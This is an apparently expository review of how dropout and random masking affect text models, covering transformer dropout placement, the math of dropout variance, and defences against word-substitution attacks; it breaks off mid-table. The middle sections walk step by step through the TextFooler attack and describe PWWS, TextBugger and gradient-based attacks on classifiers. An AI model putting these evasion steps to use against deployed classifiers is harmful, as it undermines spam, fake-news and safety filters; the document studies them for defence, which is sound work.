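# Effects of dropout on adversarial robustness and output quality in neural text models

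## Dropout, random masking and word-substitution attacks

Dropout is a method of training neural networks that sets the outputs of randomly chosen parts of the network to zero at each training step. Hinton and Srivastava (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced it to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to memorise chance patterns in its training examples and then do worse on new ones. They omitted half of the network's units at random on each training example, so that no unit could become useful only in combination with a few particular others.

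Developers of text models adopted dropout, and most switch it off after training. Some researchers leave it on to defend against word-substitution attacks rather than to reduce overfitting. In these attacks, swapping a few words for near-synonyms can often make a text classifier (a program that sorts texts under labels such as "spam" or "praise") give the wrong label. The attacker usually finds those words by submitting many versions of the text and tracking how the classifier's scores change. Dropout randomly sets values inside the classifier to zero, which makes the scores fluctuate and these measurements unreliable. A related technique, random masking, replaces randomly chosen input words with a mask symbol.

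The same randomness also takes information away from the model. This loss may barely affect a classifier choosing between two labels but seriously harm a model writing a whole translation. So when does randomness protect a text model, and how much does it reduce output quality?

### A layer of four units

A layer of a network produces a list of numbers, and each number is the output $h$ of one unit. Dropout with rate $p$ replaces every $h$ by

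$$\tilde{h} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ \dfrac{h}{1-p} & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

with a separate random draw for each unit, and new draws every time the network runs. PyTorch's *Dropout*, a ready-made module in a widely used programming library, follows this formula and sets $p$ to 0.5 unless the programmer chooses otherwise. Older papers can mislead here. For Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, so their 0.8 is a dropout rate of 0.2. Their main version also leaves the surviving units alone during training and shrinks the weights afterwards, which comes to the same thing if one adjusts the learning rate and the starting weights.

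Take four units with outputs 2, 1, 0.5 and 4. A unit in the next layer adds them up with weights 1, 1, −2 and 0.5. Without dropout the sum is 2 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 4. At a rate of 0.5 the survivors double, and three of the possible draws look like this:

| Draw | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Units 2 and 4 dropped | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
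| Unit 3 dropped | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Units 1, 2 and 4 dropped | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

All sixteen patterns are equally likely at this rate, and their average is exactly 4. With $n$ units there are $2^n$ patterns, which is why Srivastava and colleagues describe dropout as training very many "thinned" networks that share their weights.

The division by $1-p$ is what keeps the average in place. Write $r_i$ for the random factor on unit $i$, either 0 or $1/(1-p)$. Its mean is $(1-p) \cdot \frac{1}{1-p} = 1$. The mean of its square is $\frac{1}{1-p}$, so its variance is $\frac{1}{1-p} - 1 = \frac{p}{1-p}$. Because the draws are independent, the variances of the separate terms add up:

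$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_i w_i \tilde{h}_i\Big) = \frac{p}{1-p} \sum_i (w_i h_i)^2$$

In the example, the squared terms add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the variance is therefore 10 and the standard deviation is about 3.2, while the mean of the sum is 4. At a rate of 0.1, the standard deviation falls to about 1.05.

Since the formula squares each term, the standard deviation depends heavily on how the sum is divided among the units. At a dropout rate of 0.1, it is 1.33 if a single unit contributes the whole 4, but 0.13 if a hundred units contribute 0.04 each. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) showed in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* that, for linear and logistic models, training with dropout is roughly the same as training without it and adding a penalty that grows with the variance. Their printed formula for the variance mistakenly includes a factor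 of one half, which belongs only in the penalty.

The exact balance holds only for a weighted sum. Most networks pass the sum through a nonlinear function, commonly one that turns negative values into zero, and this shifts the average. In the example, the one draw that gave −2 now gives 0, and the average over the sixteen patterns rises from 4 to 4.125. That error is small, but a deep network applies many such functions. A network with dropout switched off is therefore only a good approximation to the average of its random versions.

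### Where the randomness enters a transformer

Nearly all recent text models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds a weighted mix of information from the other tokens to each token's vector, with weights that sum to one. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. A residual connection around each of these two steps adds the step's input to its output. The vectors between the first embedding and the final output are the model's hidden representations.

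*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), a survey, lists the input embeddings, the attention weights, and the output of each attention or feed-forward step just before the residual connection as the usual places for ordinary dropout. *UniDrop* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which combines several kinds of dropout in one transformer, also drops units inside the feed-forward network, in the query, key and value vectors, and in the last features before the output.

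The effect of dropout depends on where it is applied. Zeroing an entry in a token's vector removes one number out of several hundred, while zeroing an attention weight cuts one token off from another in that head for that pass. For example, a head might put weight 0.7 on one word and 0.2 and 0.1 on two others. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the largest weight is zeroed one time in ten, and if the other two survive, rescaling raises their total from 0.3 to only 0.33. Wu and colleagues warned that a high dropout rate on the attention weights risks losing critical information, and they moved some of the dropout to the neighbouring vectors to reduce that risk.

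Coarser kinds of dropout remove whole components. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) introduced dropping entire attention heads, and *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) introduced dropping entire layers, a method known as LayerDrop. *Explicit Dropout* (2026) lists the two as the structured variants of dropout. The residual connection carries the token vectors past a dropped layer, so the next layer still receives input.

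Word dropout removes or blanks whole input words at random during training. Wu and colleagues left half of the training sentences untouched and dropped each token in the rest with probability 0.2, which removes one token in ten overall. They do not rescale the remaining words or layers in their formulas to compensate for the missing ones, so not every method called dropout preserves the mean as ordinary dropout does.

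Random masking replaces randomly chosen words with a mask symbol, keeping their positions in the text. This suits models like BERT, Google's 2018 transformer, which was pretrained to fill in masked words. Defences based on random masking usually mask many copies of a text, classify each copy, and take a vote among the labels.

### During training, or afterwards

Training-time dropout, the usual practice, drops values at random only while the model is being trained. When the model is in use, PyTorch's dropout module passes every value through unchanged, so the model is static and always gives the same text the same scores. Test-time dropout continues to drop values at random during use, so the same text can get different scores, and sometimes a different label, on different runs. It requires no retraining, and most software can turn it on with one setting.

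Another option is to leave dropout on, run the model several times and average the outputs. Srivastava and colleagues compared this with the static shortcut on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Averaging took about 50 random passes per image to match the single static pass. With more passes it did slightly better, but the difference was well within one standard deviation. Because averaging improved accuracy very little in their test and took about fifty times the computation, a case for test-time dropout in a text model has to rest on a benefit other than accuracy.

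Typical dropout rates have fallen well below the original 0.5. Srivastava and colleagues often found 0.2 best for input units and 0.5 for hidden ones. According to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025), BERT, the text generator GPT-2 and the text-to-text model T5 all used 0.1. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.configuration_gpt2* sets the rate to 0.1 separately for the embeddings, the attention weights and the outputs that feed the residual connections. A twelve-layer model applies dropout afresh at several places in every layer, so the combined effect may be stronger than a rate of 0.1 suggests.

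Smaller datasets call for more dropout. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* gives 0.3 as a typical rate for them, and Wu and colleagues used 0.3 by default in their translation baseline, with fewer than 200,000 sentence pairs per language pair. Developers of large language models now tend to pretrain without dropout, since the model passes over its huge training text only once and hardly overfits. Liu and colleagues tested this practice on BERT and on two sizes of the text generator Pythia, and the models without dropout performed better.

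### How an attacker finds the words to change

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, the word-substitution attack that later studies of defences have used most consistently. The attacker knows nothing about the classifier's internals but can submit any text and see the resulting label and confidence scores.

*Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (Shen, Pu and colleagues, 2023) includes a short Amazon review that can illustrate a word-substitution attack. The buyer begins with "Great", reports that the product does what it should, and ends by saying they love its shiny black look. Suppose a classifier scores the review 0.98 for positive sentiment. TextFooler would attack it as follows.

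1. Delete one word at a time and score each shortened review. The importance of a word is the fall in the score of the correct label. If the score drops to 0.80 without "love" and to 0.85 without "Great", their importances are 0.18 and 0.13. (Where a deletion alone flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score.)
2. Sort the words by importance and discard stop words such as "the", whose replacement would wreck the grammar.
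3. For the most important word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms. These are its nearest neighbours among word vectors built for the purpose, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Keep only those with the same part of speech.
4. Put each candidate into the review. A separate program compares the meaning of the new version with the old, and TextFooler throws out candidates that change it too much. The classifier scores the rest.
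5. If some candidates flip the label, choose the one that stays closest to the original meaning, and stop. If none does, keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and return to step 3 with the next word.

The attack fails if it runs out of words to replace before the model's prediction changes. In the attacked review that Shen and colleagues print, "Grande" replaces "Great", "Ne" replaces "Does", and "iike" replaces "love". Some of these are hardly near-synonyms, although a human reader would still take the review for praise.

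The procedure worked very well against the undefended BERT of 2019. On film reviews of about 20 words, Jin and colleagues cut the model's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, using an average of 166 queries per review. On reviews of about 215 words, they cut it from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing only 6.1% of the words, but this took an average of 1,134 queries per review.

The attacker makes every choice in this procedure by comparing scores, and some of the differences are small. In the example, "love" outranks "Great" by 0.05. Random errors of a few hundredths in each score would sometimes reverse the order and make the attacker start with the wrong word.

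Two other attacks often appear alongside TextFooler. PWWS, introduced by Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, replaces words with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet and names with other names of the same type. It ranks each word by the damage its best substitute does, weighted by how much the score falls when an "unknown" marker replaces the word. TextBugger, introduced by Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) in *TextBugger*, ranks sentences, then words, and picks the most damaging of five edits: a near-synonym, an inserted space, a deleted letter, two swapped letters, or a look-alike character such as a zero for an "o".

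In this form, all three are query attacks, which build their text by repeatedly querying the target model's scores. A transfer attack builds the text on one model, or one random state of a model, and submits it to another. Shen and colleagues trained two models on the same Amazon reviews and tested attacked texts from one on the other. Only 41% of TextFooler's texts still worked, compared with 47% of TextBugger's and 58% of PWWS's. Many attacked texts evidently depend on quirks of one particular model, so a model that changes slightly on every run might resist them.

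### What the studies measure

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that a classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still labels correctly after an attacker has tried to change each one. The number of queries is the average number of times the attacker queried the model per text, and a higher number means the attack takes more work.

Attack success rate depends on which texts are counted in the denominator. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran TextFooler on 1,000 news items against an undefended BERT and reported an accuracy under attack of 36.8%, a success rate of 60.93% and 317 queries. The two percentages are consistent if BERT classified about 942 items correctly before the attack and the attack caused errors on 574 of them, since 574/942 is 60.93%. The denominator is therefore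 the number of texts BERT classified correctly before the attack. With all 1,000 texts as the denominator, the success rate would be 57.4%.

The rules of the attack affect the reported success rate even more than the choice of denominator does. Jin and colleagues had used TextFooler to reduce BERT's accuracy to 12.5% on the same news collection. Hoang and colleagues let the attacker change at most 30% of the words and capped the number of queries, which probably explains much of the gap, though they also used a different implementation of TextFooler. Shen and colleagues made success harder in another way, by requiring the attacker to raise the model's confidence in the wrong label above 0.6. A success rate from one study is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, and the safe comparison is between a defended and an undefended model under the same rules.

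Translations and summaries have no single correct label, so researchers compare them with a reference text written by a person. BLEU, the usual score for translation, counts how many of the generated text's words and runs of two, three and four words also occur in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word runs in the generated text that also appear in the reference, $c$ is the length of the generated text and $r$ is the length of the reference. The first factor lowers the score of texts that are shorter than the reference. ROUGE, the usual family of scores for summaries, mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the generated text.

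Suppose the reference is "the straps look great and hold well" and the model writes "the straps look great". Every run of words in the output matches the reference, so all four shares are 1, but the output has four words and the reference has seven, which lowers BLEU to $e^{-0.75}$, or 0.47. ROUGE-1 recall, which counts single words, is 4/7, or 0.57. Both scores measure only shared wording, so a faithful translation in different words can score badly on either.

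Some papers multiply BLEU by 100, so the 34.84 that Wu and colleagues report for their plain German-to-English transformer would be about 0.35 on the scale Shen and colleagues use. In Shen and colleagues' work, the attacker alters the source text to make the output's BLEU as low as possible, and a defence does well if the score stays high.

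## Choosing dropout when training a text classifier

The simplest way to use dropout against word-substitution attacks is to train with it and switch it off afterwards, as most developers already do, but the few direct tests have found little or no protection against disturbances chosen by an attacker. With dropout off, an attacker can read the classifier's scores without any noise, so any protection has to come from how training changed the weights. A network trained with parts of itself missing should react less to small disturbances, but the theory behind that expectation covers only random ones.

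### What dropout adds to the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are on the training examples. Wu and colleagues used a second-order approximation to work out how dropout changes the loss. Write $h_j$ for the output of unit $j$ and $L(h)$ for the loss as a function of all the outputs in the layer. Dropout multiplies each $h_j$ by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $\frac{p}{1-p}$. Write this factor as $1+\xi_j$. Each output then shifts by $\xi_j h_j$, and for small shifts the new loss is roughly

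$$L(h) + \sum_j g_j\, \xi_j h_j + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\, \xi_i \xi_j\, h_i h_j$$

Here $g_j$ is the slope of the loss with respect to unit $j$, and $H_{ij}$ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope for unit $i$ changes as unit $j$ changes.

Now average over the random draws. The mean of $\xi_j$ is 0, so the slope terms vanish. The draws are independent, so every curvature term with $i \neq j$ vanishes too. The mean of $\xi_j^2$ is the variance, $\frac{p}{1-p}$, which leaves

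$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx L(h) + \frac{p}{2(1-p)} \sum_j H_{jj}\, h_j^2$$

Dropout thus acts roughly like a penalty added to the loss, as Wager and colleagues had found for linear and logistic models. The penalty is high when the loss curves sharply with respect to units that have large outputs. Its multiplier increases ninefold, from 0.056 at a dropout rate of 0.1 to 0.5 at a rate of 0.5.

To check the approximation on the four-unit layer from the previous section, let its weighted sum of 4 be a two-label classifier's score $s$ for the correct label, with the usual loss $\ln(1+e^{-s})$. Without dropout the loss is 0.018. At a rate of 0.1 the formula gives 0.028, and the exact average over the sixteen patterns is 0.038. At a rate of 0.5 the formula gives 0.106, and the exact average is 0.248. The approximation assumes small shifts, and losing half the units is a large one, so at high rates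 the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues connect the penalty to robustness. For the usual classification loss, the curvature with respect to a unit depends mainly on how strongly the model's outputs respond to that unit, so a lower penalty means the outputs change less when the hidden representation changes slightly. By the same reasoning, word dropout penalises curvature with respect to the input, and dropping a whole layer also adds the terms with $i \neq j$. (Their printed formulas for these two cases omit the factor of one half.) They did not test any of their models with adversarial attacks.

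### Random changes and chosen changes

The formula averages over random draws, but an attacker chooses words deliberately. In the earlier example of a hundred contributions of 0.04, a dropout rate of 0.1 gave the sum a standard deviation of only 0.13. Each contribution typically moves by a third of its size, but the increases and decreases mostly cancel. If an attacker finds a change that lowers every contribution by a third, the sum falls by 1.33, ten times the standard deviation. With $n$ equal contributions the ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, or about 28 for the 768 entries of a token's vector in the base version of BERT.

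The penalty has other gaps. It contains only the terms $H_{jj}$, so the loss can still curve sharply when many units move together, as they do when one word is swapped. It also describes the loss only near the training texts, while the vector of a near-synonym may lie some distance away. Finally, if one rewriting in 10,000 flips the label, it barely affects the average loss, but a search like TextFooler's may well find it.

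Adversarial training improves robustness much more than dropout does. Each step computes which change to the word embeddings would raise the loss most, then trains the model on the changed embeddings. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared eleven defences for BERT under the same attack rules. On AG News, their best version of adversarial training raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 19.1% to 51.5%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.5% to 95.1%. Dropout was not among the eleven defences, but BERT's standard dropout rate is 0.1, so the undefended model that fell to 19.1% had presumably been trained with dropout.

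### Tests on text classifiers

An early comparison dealt with random noise. Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016), in *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, trained a convolutional network, which detects short word patterns, on four collections of short texts. They compared dropout on its last hidden layer with a sensitivity penalty, which adds to the loss a multiple of the size of its own slope with respect to that layer. For the test, they replaced each word by a blank symbol with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. At the highest noise level, the accuracies (%) were:

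| Training method | Film reviews | Subjective or objective | Product reviews | Stanford sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.5 | 89.8 | 77.9 | 77.8 |
| Dropout 0.3 | 76.7 | 89.5 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Dropout 0.5 | 76.5 | 89.9 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| Dropout 0.7 | 76.8 | 89.8 | 78.8 | 78.2 |
| Sensitivity penalty (best of four strengths) | 77.0 | 90.0 | 79.6 | 78.8 |

Dropout raised accuracy by at most 1.4 points, and the rate hardly mattered. The penalty did a little better, but its advantage is overstated because the best of four strengths was picked using the test results. Alone or combined with dropout, the penalty came out ahead in 15 of the 16 combinations of collection and noise level. At its greatest strength, however, it lowered accuracy on unaltered film reviews from 80.5% to 79.3%.

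Dropout helped more when the kind of text changed. A network trained on film reviews and tested on product reviews scored 67.5% without dropout and 71.6% with a dropout rate of 0.3. In the opposite direction, the gain was only 1.2 points. Dropout made this classifier somewhat more robust to blanked words and unfamiliar kinds of text, but these changes were not chosen to fool it.

Pal and Tople (2020) deliberately varied dropout in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*. They built classifiers for news (real or fake) and film reviews on top of GloVe, a public set of word vectors. Each classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word. One version had no dropout, and the other had a dropout rate of 0.5 inside and after the LSTM.

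For the attack, they first submitted 1,000 common words to the classifier one at a time and recorded how strongly each word pointed to either label. From these scores they trained a small model to estimate the scores of all other words. Then they took the words in a text that most supported its current label, and replaced each with whichever of its 20 nearest GloVe neighbours most supported the other label, changing at most 20% of the words. They sent no further queries to the classifier while building a text, which makes the method closer to a transfer attack than to TextFooler. The table gives the attack success rate as a percentage of the texts they sampled:

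| Label change | No dropout | Dropout 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real news to fake | 89.3 | 75.7 |
| Fake news to real | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Positive review to negative | 94.2 | 95.9 |
| Negative review to positive | 95.9 | 97.5 |

Averaged over both directions, the attack success rate fell from 80% to 76.9% on news and rose from 95% to 96.7% on reviews. The one large improvement came with a worse result in the opposite direction, so dropout may simply have made the news classifier more likely to answer "real". That would be a bad trade-off for a fake-news detector, because its most likely attackers want fake news to pass as real.

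Pal and Tople's explanation is that dropout counters overfitting, and their attack does not depend on overfitting. In their data, "Wikileaks" was more common in fake news than in real news. A classifier that relies on such a word has learned a true pattern, and it will still learn that pattern when dropout removes half its units. They suspected that a higher rate might break the reliance on single words but would reduce accuracy. I would give their explanation more weight if they had tested more than one dropout rate and used other networks besides one older type.

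Few researchers have since published tests that change only the dropout rate. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, compared rates of 0 and 0.5 in networks that detect malicious internet traffic. Their attacker knew all the weights and moved the inputs in the direction that raised the loss. Dropout made no significant difference; it slightly reduced the attack's success in the deepest network, but the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. An attacker can change the numbers in traffic records by tiny amounts, unlike words, so the result applies only loosely to text.

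*In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (2022) plots the success of the TextFooler attack on AG News against the strength of label smoothing, a method that trains a model towards slightly less than full confidence. No comparable curve seems to exist for the dropout rate of a transformer. Such a test would need more than one type of attack, because the best setting can depend on the attack. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) found that a lower learning rate (smaller training steps) improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while a higher one improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. They describe their study as the first detailed analysis of such training settings, and they name learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size, but not dropout.

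### Pretraining without dropout

Most developers start from a pretrained model, so someone else has already chosen the dropout rate for pretraining. The case for pretraining without dropout comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. They trained BERT-base on a 10-billion-token sample of web text and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters on a larger collection. The models without dropout predicted held-out text better. The Pythia models without dropout were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. After fine-tuning, BERT without dropout was better at answering questions but only marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

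Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than never using it. In a separate comparison with the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3, but the model still learned more slowly than it did without dropout.

Liu and colleagues also tested how easily they could edit facts stored in BERT. With MEND, which turns the gradient for a new fact into a targeted change of the weights, edits succeeded more often in the model pretrained without dropout, after enough training. With ReFT, which changes hidden representations instead, they found no significant difference. They suspect that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, so that an edit misses some of them. They did not test whether dropout also helps a model resist adversarial changes to its input, which is different from resisting changes to its weights.

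A model pretrained without dropout has never processed hidden representations in which some values are randomly set to zero and the rest are scaled up. If dropout is turned on later, each layer receives inputs unlike any it saw in training, and its weights were not trained with a curvature penalty that would have prepared them for those inputs. How much this matters depends on the dropout rate and the task. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) applied dropout in every layer to a single sentence of a prompt, using eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. None of the models had trained with dropout, according to their documentation.

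At high enough dropout rates, all eight models could tell which of two sentences was affected with about 80% accuracy or more. They still answered simple questions, such as which of two sentences was about animals, with at least 95% accuracy up to rates between 0.46 and 0.86, depending on the model. But these questions had only two possible answers, and dropout was not applied to the question itself, so classifying a long review with dropout on throughout is a harder test.

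Liu and colleagues' advice also assumes that the model sees its training text only once. Randomness becomes useful again when text is scarce and developers repeat it. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) tested a technique related to dropout that randomly varies how words are split into tokens. In small models trained on the same text 16 times, it lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte. Switching it off halfway through training briefly improved the loss, which then rose well above its earlier level. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports a similar pattern for repeated mathematical text, where 30 passes worked better than one but too many led to overfitting.

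### Fine-tuning over several passes

Fine-tuning a classifier usually involves several passes over a small labelled dataset, where overfitting is most likely. Liu and colleagues therefore kept dropout on during fine-tuning, even for models pretrained without it. They used a rate of 0.1 for two passes over the question-answering data and 0.15 for three passes over the sentence pairs. Fine-tuning with dropout also prepares a model somewhat for having dropout left on at inference.

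More dropout can improve clean accuracy during fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained variant of BERT, for up to 30 passes on each of eight classification tasks. The baseline already had a dropout rate of 0.1. Adding their combination of unit, layer and word dropout raised accuracy on all eight tasks, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. The largest gain was on a paraphrase task with only 3,700 training pairs. Its evaluation set has about 400 pairs, so a gain of 1.4 points means roughly six more pairs classified correctly.

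Raising the dropout rate can sharply reduce a transformer's accuracy. In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), a study of privacy attacks, raising BERT-base's rate from 0.1 to 0.4 cut its score after two passes through the training data from 0.77 to 0, which is no better than chance. Li, Cohn and Baldwin's network lost almost nothing at 0.7, but they applied dropout only once, just before the output, while BERT applies it several times in each of twelve layers. Longer training might have recovered some of BERT's accuracy. Anyone raising a transformer's rate above 0.1 should check clean accuracy after each increase, and should not count on the change to improve robustness to word substitutions.

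## Leaving dropout on when a classifier is in use

If dropout stays on while a classifier is in use, each query runs on a new random version of the model, so part of any difference between two scores comes from this randomness rather than the wording. At the usual rate of 0.1, dropout barely lowers a text classifier's clean accuracy. It slows word-substitution attacks, and many of the texts they produce no longer fool the classifier when the attacker resubmits them. Whether dropout also makes the attacks fail more often depends heavily on the model and the texts.

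### Origins in image classification

Researchers first tried this defence on image classifiers, where the attacker usually knows the network's weights. Such an attacker computes the gradient, the direction of pixel changes that raises the loss fastest, takes a small step that way and repeats. In *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) applied dropout to one layer near the output, at separate rates in training and in use. Their attacker knew both rates but had to compute gradients on randomly drawn versions of the network.

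Wang and colleagues tested dropout at test time mainly against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which they considered the strongest at the time. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the attack always succeeded against the static network. A test-time dropout rate of 0.5 cut its success to 13.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points, and even a rate of 0.1 cut its success to 24.7%. On CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, a rate of 0.7 cut its success to 43.3%. Wang and colleagues attributed these reductions to the spread of the gradients, which point in somewhat different directions for each random version of the network, so the attacker's steps partly cancel out.

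Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, proposed dropping mainly the units that matter least. Their method draws units at random, with replacement and with probability proportional to the size of their outputs, and zeroes every unit it never draws. If a unit's share of the layer's total is $q$ and the method makes $r$ draws, the unit survives with probability $1-(1-q)^r$, and its output is divided by that probability to preserve the average. With four draws from the earlier layer with outputs 2, 1, 0.5 and 4, the unit with output 4 survives 95% of the time and the unit with output 0.5 only 24% of the time. Since the large outputs mostly survive, a developer can add the method to a finished network without retraining it.

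Dhillon and colleagues also tested plain dropout and found it added hardly any robustness. They suspected that training with dropout makes all the random versions of a network compute nearly the same thing. Their result is hard to reconcile with the large effects Wang and colleagues reported, but the two teams used different networks and attackers. Dhillon and colleagues' attacker averaged the gradient over repeated random passes, which removes much of the noise.

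A later attack defeated activation pruning itself. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, first corrected an earlier attack, which had seemed to work only because the defence was re-implemented incorrectly. Against the correct version, that attack succeeded less than half the time, even after 10,000 steps. But images built to fool the undefended network also fooled the defended one 70% of the time, so they ran the defended network forwards as usual and took the gradients from the undefended network, with no units dropped. This cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 83% to 0.1%.

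Random defences for text have had less of this scrutiny. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) covers three text defences that randomly corrupt the input and then restore it. It found no published attack adapted to how these defences work that had broken any of them.

### How noise disturbs the ranking of words

An attacker on a text classifier usually has no access to its gradients and works from differences between its scores. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) attacked a convolutional classifier with 5% dropout left on. An older attack, which replaced one word at a time, did poorly, and they suggested that the gain from a single word was too small to distinguish from the dropout noise. Their own attack changed up to five words per step. On news articles, with at most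 20% of the words changed, it succeeded 45.4% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the older attack. However, it also used gradients to pick the words, and they did not repeat the comparison with dropout off, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to noise.

Hoang and colleagues used the effect in a defence called AdvFooler, which adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to the hidden representations instead of dropping units. Their main theorem describes how noise in one layer changes the importance an attacker measures for a word.

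Let $h$ be the hidden representation of the full text and $\tilde{h}$ that of the text with one word deleted. If $s$ is the score of the correct label as a function of the hidden representation, the importance of the word is $I = s(h) - s(\tilde{h})$. Now add noise $v$ to $h$, with each entry drawn independently with mean 0 and variance $\nu$. When the noise is small,

$$s(h+v) \approx s(h) + \sum_j a_j v_j$$

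where $a_j$ is the slope of the score with respect to entry $j$. The variance of the last term is $\nu \sum_j a_j^2$, or $\nu \lVert a \rVert^2$. The query with the deleted word gets its own fresh noise and has its own slopes $\tilde{a}_j$. Because the two draws are independent, their variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(I) \approx \nu \left( \lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde{a} \rVert^2 \right)$$

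Hoang and colleagues print the two norms without squares, but the linear approximation in their proof requires squared norms. Doubling all the slopes doubles the noise in the score and quadruples its variance, and only the squared version gives this result. With two slopes of 3 and 4 and $\nu = 0.01$, a single score has a variance of 0.25, but the printed formula gives 0.05. The error does not affect their argument that more noise makes the ranking of words less reliable.

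The same steps work for dropout. Dropout shifts unit $j$ by $\xi_j h_j$, where $\xi_j$ has variance $\frac{p}{1-p}$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(I) \approx \frac{p}{1-p} \left( \sum_j (a_j h_j)^2 + \sum_j (\tilde{a}_j \tilde{h}_j)^2 \right)$$

Dropout disturbs each unit in proportion to its output, so units that output zero are unaffected, whereas Gaussian noise disturbs every unit equally. If nine units each add 0.05 to the score and the rest add almost nothing, the standard deviation of the score is 0.05 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 0.15 at a rate of 0.5.

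Both formulas assume that the classifier draws a new dropout mask for each query. If it dropped the same units every time, most of the noise would cancel between two texts that differ by one word, because their hidden representations are similar. A developer who fixes the random seed to get reproducible outputs has in effect gone back to a static model.

The earlier Amazon review scores 0.98 in full, 0.80 without "love" and 0.85 without "Great". The importances are 0.18 and 0.13, so the attacker should start with "love". Suppose each score now varies with a standard deviation of 0.03, close to the average of 0.029 that Shen and colleagues measured for the model's confidence on unaltered Amazon reviews with 10% dropout. The three scores might then be 0.97, 0.84 and 0.82 in one set of draws. That makes the importances 0.13 for "love" and 0.15 for "Great", so the attacker wrongly starts with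 "Great".

The error in the full review's score does not affect the order, since it enters both importances equally. The order depends on the gap of 0.05 between the two shortened reviews' scores. Each score has a standard deviation of 0.03, so the gap has a standard deviation of $0.03\sqrt{2}$, or 0.042. If the noise follows a bell curve, the order reverses 12% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.05 per score it reverses 24% of the time, and with 0.10, 36%.

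Swapping the top two words in TextFooler's ranking barely weakens the attack, because TextFooler will probably try both. The attack weakens more when unimportant words displace important ones, which happens more easily in a long text, where deleting any single word barely changes the score. When Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on BERT with words chosen at random instead of by rank, accuracy after the attack was more than 45% higher on all three of their datasets. Noise that scrambled the ranking completely would therefore stop most attacks, but dropout at 0.1 scrambles it only partly.

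Dropout noise can also help the attacker. A query attack ends as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label, and with dropout on, a text close to the boundary between two labels may get the wrong one by chance. If the attacker submits 100 variants of a text, and each has an independent 1% chance of being mislabeled this way, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The noise makes the search longer, which gives the attacker more chances to get such an error.

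### Results with Gaussian noise

In Hoang and colleagues' experiments, the noise clearly hindered the attacker more than it helped. The table shows their results for TextFooler on 1,000 texts per dataset, without the noise and then with it. IMDB is a collection of film reviews. As before, the success rate counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Model and texts | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Queries per text |
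|---|---|---|---|---|
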